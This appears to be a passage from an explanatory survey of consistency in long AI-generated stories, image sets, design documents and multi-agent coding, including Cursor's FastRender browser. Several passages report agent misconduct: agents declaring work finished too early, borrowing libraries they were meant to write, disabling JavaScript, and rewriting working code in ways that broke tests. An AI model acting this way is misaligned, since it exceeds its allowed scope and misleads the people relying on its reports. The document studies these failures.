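Wan and Chen found another reason: a judge reports a smaller share of the errors in a longer text. When their judge read whole stories, it listed an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, about half as many per word. To compare lengths fairly, they had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, except for abandoned plot elements, which it could report from anywhere.

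They used this method to test NstAgent, which also keeps a structured record of past events, promises the plot has yet to fulfil and each character's current state. It lets the model search and reread earlier chapters. They compared NstAgent with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. Both followed the same outlines, for 100 prompts at most lengths and 50 at the longest. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words.

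| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Much of the rise in the contradiction rate between 10,000 and 20,000 words is to be expected, because the shortest stories are checked from their first page, where there is little to contradict. Beyond 20,000 words, the rate hardly changes with the summary and falls slightly with NstAgent, even though the stories become five times as long. The structured record lowered the rate, but the rate doesn't change much with length under either method.

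These densities are much higher than those in the ConWriter study, mainly because the stories were judged differently. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories directly, it scored 6.2 here on the measure that counts subtypes, compared with 0.66 at 12,000 words in the ConWriter study. The prompts and lengths differed somewhat, but the gap is tenfold, so densities from different judges can't be compared.

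Facts can drift even when the rate of contradictions stays steady. In one story written with the rolling summary, Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. By chapter 36, the summary gave her birth year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives the date as 6 February 1963. Each rewrite of the summary started from the previous version, so a small change could carry over and later become a precise date.

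NstAgent avoids some of this by storing each event as a separate entry that later updates do not change. Rereading the original text matters at least as much. On the 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the density from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for rereading and correcting chapters raised it to 9.8.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In the pair of 10,000-word stories where NstAgent did worst against the summary, it called a character Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The judge reported 15 contradictions in that story and 6 in the one written with the summary. Once the wrong name is in the record, checking each new chapter against the record would not catch the error, so someone also has to check the record against the story.

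## Sets of images with a shared character and style

An image model that makes each picture from a separate prompt can draw the same character's coat differently each time, because text rarely describes a coat closely enough to determine how it looks. Illustrators face the same problem when a novelist mentions a coat once and they have to draw it on every page.

*Why Settle for One?* (Jia et al., June 2025) tests whether image models can produce a matching set from one instruction. Its benchmark, T2IS-Bench (short for "text to image set"), has 596 tasks in 26 subcategories, from children's books to cooking steps. Most tasks call for three to five images.

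The researchers score three kinds of consistency. *Identity* means that a character or object keeps its features, such as shape and colour. *Style* covers the drawing technique and palette. *Logic* means that causes, effects and surroundings fit together from one image to the next.

One task is to show four stages in drawing a snowman. The first image has a round head with a tilted hat, the second adds a body and arms, the third adds flowers and a small bag, and the fourth is the finished drawing. The hat should stay the same (identity), the lines should look like one person drew them (style), and the arms added in the second image should remain in the third (logic).

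### From an instruction to a score

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each instruction into two to four criteria for each kind of consistency. For the snowman, one criterion might be whether the hat has the same shape in both images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts several images at once, then receives the images two at a time, in order, with each criterion as a yes-or-no question.

The score depends on how strongly the model leans towards "Yes". Before it answers, the model assigns a number to every possible next word. With $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the numbers it gives "Yes" and "No", the score for one question is

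$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The score is 0.5 if the two numbers are equal and 0.73 if the one for "Yes" is higher by 1. The set's score for identity, style or logic is the average over all pairs. A narrow lead for "Yes" counts for less than a wide one, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the set met 40% of its criteria.

To check the model against people, the researchers had three annotators judge each of 200 image pairs. The majority's yes-or-no verdicts had a correlation of 0.78 with the model's. When the annotators instead rated consistency from 0 to 5, their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the model's probabilities. The second figure matters more because the benchmark uses the probabilities, which account for only about 37% of the variation in people's ratings. The annotators judged visual consistency in general, so the test doesn't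 show how well the model judges logic.

Pairing the images in order can also miss a gradual change, as in set C of the button example, because in a set of five the model never compares the first image with the last. Jia and colleagues found such a case themselves, in a row of five product pictures whose logo differed most between the first and last.

### Drawing the images together

FLUX.1, the image model that Jia and colleagues used, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. If it draws four snowmen separately, they have only the text in common, and many different hats fit the words "tilted hat". The researchers' own method, AutoT2IS, lets the pictures affect each other as they form:

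1. DeepSeek-R1 writes a detailed prompt for each image and one shared prompt for whatever they should have in common.
2. For the first 2 of 20 steps, FLUX.1 works on each image separately, which settles roughly what it will contain.
3. FLUX.1 then joins the noisy images into a grid and processes them together for the other 18 steps. Each image draws on its own prompt, the shared prompt and the other images, but not on the other images' prompts.

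AutoT2IS finishes all the images in a set of up to five at the same time, so errors can't build up from one image to the next. It makes larger sets in overlapping groups of four. The last two images of one group become the fixed first two of the next, so any mistake in them carries over.

When the researchers replaced the detailed prompts with ordinary captions but still drew the images together, average consistency fell from 0.376 to 0.241. FLUX.1 scored 0.293 with captions written by Gemini, even though it drew each image separately. The captions may have differed in quality, but the written description of what the images share seems to matter at least as much as how the model draws them.

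### The scores from 2025

The table gives the main results on a scale from 0 to 1. "Prompt match" is the average of three scores for how well each image fits its own description.

| System | Identity | Style | Logic | Prompt match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.285 | 0.780 | 0.409 |
| Gemini captions, FLUX.1 images | 0.249 | 0.302 | 0.328 | 0.789 | 0.490 |
| AutoT2IS | 0.359 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.743 | 0.515 |
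| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.428 | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.743 | 0.509 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.383 | 0.680 | 0.501 |
| AutoT2IS prompts, GPT-4o images | 0.441 | 0.520 | 0.416 | 0.759 | 0.571 |

AutoT2IS scored higher than GPT-4o overall, although GPT-4o was better at all three kinds of consistency. Consistency has a weight of only 0.5 in the overall score, and AutoT2IS did better on the other two parts, prompt match (0.3) and looks (0.2). GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it could return only one image at a time, so the researchers had it draw a grid, which they then cut up.

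These models are now outdated. The benchmark also has no sets by human illustrators, so it is hard to say how bad a score of 0.4 was, even at the time.

### Where current models stand

Current models can follow a detailed description of a character quite reliably. IMG.LY's *AI cannot hold a character across scenes yet* compares 26 models that each drew one described character in three scenes, three times over. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored highest, at 4.86 out of 5, followed by three models at 4.72, including GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. The top score in an earlier edition, with 15 models, was 3.89.

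IMG.LY sells an image editor, which its page recommends as the remedy for inconsistent characters. The company scored only nine pictures per model, and thirteen of the models have the same score, 3.75, which suggests a coarse scale. It scored each picture against a checklist of details such as hair and clothing, so two different men in the right coat could both get full marks. The scores therefore measure whether a model followed the description more than whether it drew the same person.

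Likeness is harder to measure. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) had people judge only pictures of themselves or of someone they knew, because strangers miss subtle differences. The study also used face-recognition software, and covered about 300 subjects in total. It found that models with high image quality and good instruction following could still lose a person's likeness, and that the loss grew with repeated edits to an image, which is drift in the strict sense. However, all three researchers work for Phota Labs, which offers a product for preserving identity.

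A model can also draw characters consistently while the places they visit change from image to image. In *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 rate illustrated stories of about nine images on a scale of 1 to 5. The open model BAGEL scored 3.38 for its characters but 1.44 for its scenes. Their own system first draws reference pictures of the characters, then looks up earlier images of a place whenever the story returns there. It scored 3.35 for scenes, up from 2.61 with another way of managing the same underlying model's memory, while the score for characters rose only from 3.46 to 3.62.

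### When an object has changed

A picture should sometimes differ from the earlier ones. *PROPS* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep track of an object's current look. In one example, a man sits in front of a plaque that someone replaced two pictures earlier. The next request says only that he now wears headphones, so the model has to use the previous pictures to work out which plaque to show.

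Each history has two versions, identical except for the look of one object. The model has to draw plaque A after one version and plaque B after the other, and add the headphones both times. A model that ignores the history and draws its default plaque can get only one of the two right. Copying an earlier picture doesn't work either, because the headphones would be missing.

The table shows results on 600 such pairs. The last two columns give percentages of individual images.

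| System | Pairs passed | Did what the request said | Kept the current look |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 planning, GPT Image 2.5 drawing | 71.0% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 88.5% | 75.4% |
| Seedream 5 | 45.7% | 87.5% | 68.2% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 39.3% | 89.4% | 65.8% |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 29.8% | 88.5% | 47.6% |

All five systems followed the prompts about equally well, so someone who checked each new picture only against its own prompt could hardly tell the systems apart.

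In the best system, a language model acts as the planner. It reads the history, selects which earlier pictures to give the image model, and writes the image model's instructions. Hao and colleagues tested whether the planner or the image model matters more. They started with a weaker pairing, Qwen3.8 as planner and Qwen-Image-Edit as image model, which passed 19.1% of pairs. Replacing only the image model with GPT Image 2.5 raised this to 29.3%, while replacing only the planner with GPT-5.6 raised it to 55.7%. Qwen3.8 selected the picture that showed the current look 60% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.6.

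The researchers call the failure "prop drift", but it grew only slightly with distance. SenseNova-U1.5 passed 45.9% of pairs when an object had to match the opening picture, and 41.2% when that picture was eight shots back. Results were much worse when a later picture had made the opening one out of date. Nano Banana 2 passed only 29.3% of those pairs, compared with 62.7% of pairs that depended on the opening picture. The best system did not have this weakness, passing 78.7% and 76.0% respectively.

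### Good style, failed logic

A set of images can score well on style but badly on logic. On T2IS-Bench, AutoT2IS scored 0.520 for style and 0.509 for logic on the character tasks, but 0.405 for style and 0.237 for logic on the story tasks. The criteria vary with the task, so some of that difference may come from harder questions.

Newer models show a similar split. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (Wu and Huang, 2026) had eight models draw 750 processes, each in four panels, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. For example, if someone pours milk into a glass, the glass should fill only once the pouring starts, and the bottle should end up emptier. GPT Image 2 did best, with an average of 7.86 out of 10. Several other models scored reasonably well for visual quality but much lower for motion, the order of events, and cause and effect. Common errors included a container that stayed full after someone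 had poured from it. Each panel could look plausible alone, so a judge would need to compare panels to notice such errors.

Systems can also rank differently depending on the kind of consistency measured. In *LogiStory* (2026), GPT-Image-1 had the most consistent characters and style, but the researchers' own system, which plans the logic of the story, scored higher on cause and effect.

Personality falls outside all three of Jia and colleagues' categories. A shy character can keep the same face and coat throughout a book but stop seeming shy. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that models portray such a trait reliably only when the prompt turns it into something visible. For example, the prompt might place the character half behind a door.

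How an evaluator phrases the question also affects the result. Hao and colleagues found that four common measures of image similarity all ranked an exact copy of the opening picture above the correct next one. They then had three AI judges rate each picture from 0 to 10, once alongside its own history and once alongside a version of that history in which the object looked different. The judges rated the picture higher with its own history only 52–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

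One of those judges, Gemma-4, did much better with a narrower question. Given close-ups of the two possible objects and asked which one, if either, appeared in the new picture, it matched a person's verdict 86% of the time. But this method requires knowing which object to ask about. Hao and colleagues knew because they had changed the object themselves, while an art director checking a finished picture book would first have to notice that, for example, a coat had changed.

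## Requirements and design documents written from one codebase

A program's requirements and its architecture document have to agree even though they describe different things. For example, the requirements might include letting users reset their passwords, while the architecture document describes an account service that sends emails. To check whether the two agree, a reader has to work out which part of the design meets each requirement.

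In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had models write requirements and design documents from existing code, because AI developers want such documents as training data and few projects keep good ones. They then had an agent rebuild programs from the documents.

### Three documents from one codebase

The researchers selected 10,764 public repositories in Java, Python, C, C++ and C#. For each one, a model wrote three documents:

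- The *stakeholder intent* describes in ordinary prose what the program is for, as a customer might at the start of a project.
- The requirements list what the program must do and how fast, secure or reliable it must be.
- The architecture describes the main parts and how they connect, with diagrams.

A static analysis tool first produced a *dependency graph*, which lists each of the program's modules and the other modules it uses. The model received this graph and a few project files, such as the README, instead of the source code. For Microsoft's `markitdown`, the graph is 8,000 tokens, compared with 85,000 for the code. This makes it practical to process thousands of repositories, but the graph leaves out what happens inside each function.

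The model wrote each document in a separate request, without access to the other two. Any agreement between them therefore had to come from the shared input or the model's own tendencies.

To compare generators, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-120B each write all three documents for the same 1,000 repositories.

### Counting the links between documents

An AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, read the three documents for each program together. It linked each requirement to the intent items it refines, meaning that it makes them more specific, and to the architecture elements that carry it out. *Link coverage* is the share of intent items, or of architecture elements, that have at least one such link:

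$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{items linked to at least one requirement}}{\text{all items}}$$

Suppose a town library has a lending program with these requirements:

| Requirement | Intent item it refines | Elements that carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| A reader can reserve a book that is on loan | Readers can reserve books online | Reservation service, loan database |
| The program emails readers three days before a book is due | Readers get reminders | Mail sender, loan database |
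| Staff can list overdue books | Staff can follow up late returns | Staff page, loan database |
| The program encrypts passwords | None | Account service |

The intent document also has a fourth item, that blind readers can use the site, and the architecture has a sixth element, a payment gateway. Neither has a requirement, so the requirements cover 3 of 4 intent items (75%) and 5 of 6 architecture elements (83%). Access for blind readers is a forgotten need, while the payment gateway may be the kind of unnecessary feature that worried Willison.

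The password requirement doesn't refine any intent item, but this doesn't lower either score. Adding a requirement can raise coverage but never lower it, which favours generators that write long lists.

In the real documents, the requirements covered 63–72% of intent items and 78–87% of architecture elements, depending on the generator. When the researchers swapped in requirements from another repository chosen at random, coverage fell to 5% and 10%.

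Without that control, the first figures would be hard to interpret, because a judge asked to find links may find them almost anywhere, and a requirement such as "the program records errors" fits most designs. If the library program received the requirements of a photo editor, the judge might link "the program saves the user's work" to the loan database, giving a coverage of 0% and 17%. If the real control had come out at 60%, coverage of 63–72% would have been very little evidence that the documents agreed. It came out at 5% and 10%, so most of the links must depend on the documents describing the same program.

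The control is easy, though, because a random repository probably does something quite different, so the judge could reject most links by topic alone. Requirements from another lending program, or from an older version of the same one, would be a harder test. A link also doesn't establish that two statements are compatible. If the intent document promised reminders a week before the due date, a judge could still link it to a requirement to send them three days before.

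### Clear documents, doubtful facts

The judge also rated each document separately from 1 to 5. The table gives four of the seven ratings, averaged over the three kinds of document, and the share of architecture diagrams that rendered without errors.

| Generator | Consistency | Clarity | Correctness | Level of abstraction | Working diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.31 | 4.14 | 3.02 | 2.85 | 94% |
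| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.84 | 3.96 | 2.42 | 2.41 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.60 | 3.92 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 58% |

Consistency here means that a document doesn't contradict itself, as the story benchmarks measured within one long text. Correctness means that evidence from the repository supports the document's claims. Every generator scored 1.29 to 1.49 points lower on correctness than on consistency.

A document or set of documents can be consistent but wrong if it repeats the same error throughout. Suppose the library's README still lists email reminders, a feature that a programmer removed last year. A model that relies on the README could include reminders in the intent, the requirements and the architecture. The judge would link all three, and coverage would be as high as if the feature existed. As in set A of the button example, the documents would agree with each other but not with the code they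 describe.

The correctness ratings are uncertain. The judge had the same graph and project files as the generators, not the full code, so it may have marked down some true claims. Sas and colleagues didn't calibrate the ratings against human judgments and use them only for comparison. Ratings were more favorable in *CIAO* (2026), where a model read the source code itself and developers rated the resulting architecture documents as accurate. But as Sas and colleagues note, that study covered only 22 small repositories, and most of the reviewers were researchers who had contributed to them.

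Reviewers in *CIAO* complained most often about diagrams. In the larger study, 3,666 diagrams did not render, and 83% of these drew a connection to an element they never declared. In 69% of those cases, another diagram in the same document did declare it. A simple program can find these missing declarations.

Design documents can be readable but poorly grounded in the requirements, even when the model is given those requirements. In *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models designed architectures for 68 projects from written requirements. An AI judge gave the designs 3.4 to 4.0 out of 5 for readability, but 1.6 to 2.6 for how well a reader could trace their parts to the requirements.

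A strict automatic check can also pass two artifacts that share a mistake. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a requirement and a C program and asked for a formal specification, a set of precise conditions that a verifier can compare with the program. In 903 cases the program was wrong, so a faithful specification should have failed the comparison. GPT-5.5 wrote 727 specifications with valid syntax, of which 33 passed, and the researchers classified 27 of those as having copied the program's error. Such cases were rare, but a failed comparison wasn't good evidence that a specification was faithful, because the researchers could confirm a match with the requirement for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

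### Rebuilding a program from its documents

Sas and colleagues also tested the documents without an AI judge, by having a coding agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from scratch. In one condition the agent received only the intent document, and in the other it received all three. In both conditions it also got a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests use, and 30% of the tests. They graded the result with the other 70%, which were hidden from the agent. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In each condition, it built each library three times from Gemma's documents and three times from Qwen3.5's.

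The hidden tests measure whether the new library behaves like the old one. To measure whether it has the same structure, the researchers compared its module names with those of the original, excluding names that the list had revealed. If the original has five such modules and the agent creates four, three of which match, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.67.

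| Measure | Intent only | All three documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Module F1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Original modules recreated (recall) | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The difference in tests passed is within the margin of error (95% interval −1.6 to +5.8 points). The gain in module F1 is larger than the margin of error and appeared in 17 of the 24 libraries where the researchers could measure it. The tests alone would not have shown this effect, just as the screenshots of the online-shop pages hardly changed when the pages' components improved.

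The requirements and architecture may still help with behaviour when a stronger agent uses them. The agent tested ran out of steps in 69% of runs and passed only about half of the tests it could see, so its ability probably limited the results in both conditions.

Qwen3.5's documents named 45% of the missing modules and Gemma's named 30%, but Qwen3.5's did not help the agent significantly more. The researchers infer that the agent benefited from how the documents divided up the program, not just from a list of names, although 24 libraries is a small sample for ruling out a difference. The gain also came in the part of the design that the generators had the most information about, since a dependency graph mostly records modules, so it is weaker evidence that the documents were right about what the modules do.

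### When the documents and the code disagree

Suppose a method is documented as returning an empty list when a search finds nothing, but its code raises an error. A reader can see that the two conflict, but not which one is wrong. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tests how language models judge such conflicts. The researchers took the code of 456 Java methods from 25 real systems, along with each method's documentation, signature (the inputs and outputs it declares) and the start of a test, and planted a fault in the documentation, the code or both. Seven models had to report any conflict and rank the four sources by reliability, without being told what had changed. They gave 22,339 valid responses.

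The models detected 67–94% of the documentation faults, but they also reported conflicts in 6–39% of the unaltered cases. Detection rates exceeded each model's false-alarm rate by 55–77 percentage points for documentation faults, but by only 14–43 points for code faults. In the tests of direct contradictions, detection was 21–43 points lower when only the code was changed than when both were changed.

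Perhaps the models read a plausible description and treated the code as matching it. The code faults may also have been harder to spot, because changing one comparison sign is less noticeable than rewriting a sentence. The researchers balanced the faults across three levels of severity, but a severe fault may still be less conspicuous in code than in prose.

Models that detected a conflict often did not reflect it in their rankings. When the code was at fault, no model reliably ranked the code lower. Six of the seven models were about as confident when they missed a conflict as when they found one. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current.

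Newer agents also tend to follow the written document when it conflicts with the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file specified one convention, such as printing messages, while all the existing code used another, such as a logging tool. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to match the file, and in 17 of those 20 the changes broke the project's tests.

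Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%. The agents could follow either source, but they needed to know which one represented the intended vision. In these projects it was the code, because the researchers had deliberately made the documentation out of date. If a team had just written down a new convention and not yet updated its code, the same sentence would make agents preserve the old convention.

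An outdated document can also be worse than none. In an experiment in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents chose the better of two coding practices in 33% of decisions when there was no written standard, in all of them when a standard specified the better practice, and in none when it specified the worse one.

Agents may leave a mismatch between a document and the code in place even after running into it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents bugs to fix in three real projects whose instruction files named folders that had since moved. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the outdated line, so the next agent would face it again.

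### Checking a rebuilt document against its source

New documents are easier to compare with their source when each statement has a record of where it came from. *ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) used models to break seven existing requirements documents into statements small enough to check separately. For example, one section says that a product uses the Qt graphics library and must run on every operating system Qt supports. The models split this into two statements, one about a component and one about portability. They then turned each statement into a short document of a suitable type, such as a use case or a quality constraint, with an identifier that links back to the original section.

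For four of the seven, GPT-4o combined these short documents into a new requirements document. The researchers found the passage in the new text closest to each of 473 original statements and scored it in two ways. One score measures how similar the wording and topic are, and the other, AlignScore, estimates whether the passage supports the statement. For example, "The product must run on Windows" is similar to the Qt statement but doesn't support it.

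Average similarity was 0.69 to 0.75 out of 1. Median support was higher, at 0.76 to 0.84, so most statements were supported by the passage that resembled them most. But in two of the four documents, a quarter of the statements scored below 0.1, which means they had almost no support in that passage. Some of these low scores may come from rephrasing or from support spread over several passages.

The 473 statements also included only what had made it into a short document. To measure what was lost before that point, the researchers split the original text into two-sentence passages and checked whether something similar to each remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53–84% of the passages, depending on the document, and GPT-4o kept as little as 24%. Some of the loss was deliberate, because the process removes repetition and vague remarks.

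The statements the models extracted were nevertheless accurate, with median support scores typically between 0.96 and 0.99. A reviewer who checked each statement against the original would find few errors and might not notice how much was missing. To find the omissions, the reviewer would have to check whether each passage of the original is covered in the new documents.

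## A web browser written by hundreds of agents

When many agents write a program at the same time, each one makes decisions without seeing what the others are deciding. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had many agents write a web browser called FastRender. They worked for about a week and produced more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. A browser is a hard test of coherence because its parts depend closely on each other. One part reads the page, another applies the style rules, another works out where everything goes, and another runs the page's JavaScript code.

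Wilson Lin, the engineer behind FastRender, mentions hundreds of workers in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. He later told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each large machine. The figures are compatible because Cursor divided the browser into several streams of work, each with its own machine and team. At 300 agents per machine, 2,000 agents would make about seven teams.

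### Equal agents and a shared file

Lin first gave every agent equal status. The agents shared one file that listed who was doing what, and each agent read it, claimed a task and updated its progress. A *lock*, which only one agent could hold at a time, was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. An agent was supposed to take the lock before editing the file and release it afterwards.

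Some agents failed to release the lock or crashed while holding it, and some edited the file without it. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. If an agent needs the lock for a fraction $f$ of the time a task takes, one lock can support at most $1/f$ agents working at full speed, and adding more only makes the queue longer. A limit of two or three implies that agents held the lock for between a third and a half of each task.

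Lin then tried *optimistic concurrency control*, which needs no lock. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of the file, and B saves a change, which creates version 8. When A tries to save, the system rejects the change because A's copy is out of date, and A has to read the file again. This was simpler and more robust, but it only prevented conflicting edits and didn't affect which tasks the agents chose. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

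### Planners, workers and a judge

The next design gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each completed one task without talking to other workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. According to Lin, this design solved most of the coordination problems.

*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, February 2026) describes the versions in between. In one, a planner laid out all the work in advance and an "executor" agent was responsible for completing it. Each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished, and agents that went in the wrong direction couldn't change course until the next cycle. Lin then merged the planner and the executor into a single agent that ran continuously. This agent had so many jobs that it sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself, or declared the project finished too early.

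The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and can hand part of it to a sub-planner, which can divide its part again. Workers at the bottom of the tree write the code in their own copies of the repository. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and any departures from the task. During the interview with Willison, one team of 9 planners and 111 active workers was building the part of FastRender that handles style rules. In the February account, this design has no judge, because Lin had found that agents were reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do.

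Cursor also tried an *integrator*, a single agent that checked and merged every worker's changes to control quality across the whole project. But hundreds of workers had to wait for it. FastRender's agents peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, which would have given one integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed the role because workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. This made the system faster, but it meant that no single agent checked all the code before it was merged.

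Agents that ran for a long time still lost sight of the goal. Lin calls this loss of focus drift, and it could cause the finished code to drift too. In a later article, Lin attributes it to a limit on how much an agent can keep in mind. An agent that does a whole project alone has to remember the overall plan while it works on details, and focusing on one makes it neglect the other. Separating planning from coding helps, but in January Cursor still had to restart agents periodically.

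By February the system also told agents to rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, to summarise their work when they ran out of room, and to question their assumptions. A fresh agent inherits its predecessor's confusion only if the notes contain it. But rewriting notes can also introduce errors, as in the story where repeated summaries changed Dr. Vale's year of birth. Lin's articles don't compare runs with and without these measures, so it's unclear how much they helped.

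### Where the vision was kept

Workers knew nothing about the larger system, so they needed another source for the intended vision. The most detailed description of what the browser should do was the official web standards, which came from outside Cursor and were included in the repository. The agents' comments in the code refer to them. Agents could also compare screenshots of their pages with a correct image, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of mistakes in their code. A worker on table layout could therefore check much of its work without knowing what the others were doing.

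A web standard does not determine how to organise the code, though. It may define how wide a table column should be, but not whether the layout code should be one component or five. The planners made those choices, guided by instructions that Lin had written. Nobody could redirect the agents during a run, only stop them, so any gap in the instructions remained until the next run. Lin describes several:

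| What the instructions left open | What happened |
|---|---|
| Which features in the standards mattered most | Agents worked at length on obscure, rarely used ones |
| How fast the browser should be | Agents neglected speed until Lin set explicit time limits |
| Which existing libraries agents could use | Agents borrowed parts they were supposed to write |
| How the first, simpler version would later grow | Its architecture was unfit for a full browser |

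Cursor's tree of planners and workers resembles the division of labour that Brooks recommended, but in the early runs the specification included little about the browser's internal design. The instructions for a later run named the libraries the agents must not use, which corrected the earlier reliance on outside code. The agents in that run also split the code into many self-contained packages. Most of the program was broken for a few days before the agents got it working again.

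Lin found that constraints work better than instructions. For example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish the work. This finding is based on practice, without published figures, and may not hold for every rule. In the test by Tsuchida and colleagues, agents obeyed a "never" rule less often than a direct order.

### What outsiders found in the code

Lin's January article states that despite the size of the codebase, "new agents can still understand it and make meaningful progress". Two days after it appeared, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and that Cursor had accepted recent changes even though they failed the project's automatic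 checks.

Part of the explanation is that Lin deliberately allowed small errors. When the system required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could bring it to a halt, with many agents trying to fix the same thing. Lin says that agents instead fixed errors soon after they appeared, so the error rate stayed small and constant. A program can be in this steady state and still never compile. The average number of errors present at any moment is

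$$\text{errors present} = \text{new errors per hour} \times \text{hours each error lasts}$$

Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 2% of them add an error, and each error lasts half an hour. Then 10 errors are present on average. If errors come and go independently, the chance of finding none at a given moment is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A single error can stop the program compiling, so it would almost never compile even though it was not getting worse. In the button example's terms, this would be an offset rather than drift. Lin plans for these errors by having an agent take a snapshot of the code and repair it before each release. But neither of Lin's articles on the browser includes error counts over time, so the claim that the error rate was constant rests on Lin's observation.

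Cursor soon added build instructions, and by 19 January the browser worked. Willison's note, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describes building it and opening a few pages. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them.

Critics also disputed Cursor's description of the browser as built "from scratch". A forum user, nindalf, listed borrowed components, including two for reading pages and style rules from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started. Agents had also copied and modified Taffy, a library that handles two common methods of page layout. Willison took the visible glitches as a sign that FastRender was not just a wrapper around an existing engine. Both have a point, since the agents wrote a great deal of code but borrowed some parts they would have had to write themselves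 to build a browser from scratch. Lin agreed that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts, and said the instructions had never covered the question.

Agents on the same project can produce two solutions to one problem, as happened with FastRender's JavaScript engine. While some agents were writing an engine, another agent needed one sooner, so it added an existing engine, QuickJS, intending it to be replaced later. JavaScript did not work at all when Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison, because an agent had switched it off while the work continued. Each choice was reasonable for the agent that made it, even though the combined result was not what the project needed.

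The most systematic outside review came from Software Improvement Group, a firm that sells tools for analysing code and so has a commercial interest in finding maintainability problems. *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The code scored 2.1 for architecture because its components were tightly connected and hard to change separately. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a codebase with four stars, its target for new systems. It published no separate figure for duplicated code.

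These scores don't directly contradict Lin, since they predict how hard the code would be for people, not agents, to change. Like erosion, they also don't compare the code with any plan for FastRender. To test Lin's statement directly, researchers could give new agents equally difficult tasks early and late in the project and check whether they did worse late in the project. Lin later conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

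embedding-shapes responded to FastRender by building a browser with one Codex agent. In three days, according to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, they produced 20,000 lines of fairly readable code that displayed his website almost correctly. It used no Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison puts FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, or 80 times as many. FastRender was attempting much more, including JavaScript, so the ratio says little about waste. The smaller project also had a skilled person directing the agent throughout, so it doesn't show that one agent would do better than a team without that help.

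### One model or a team on small projects

A fairer comparison gives the same model the same project twice, once alone and once as part of a team. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 46 small web applications, such as calculators and simple games. The benchmark has 244 requirements and 703 tests, which click and type as a user would. A requirement counts as met only if all of its tests pass.

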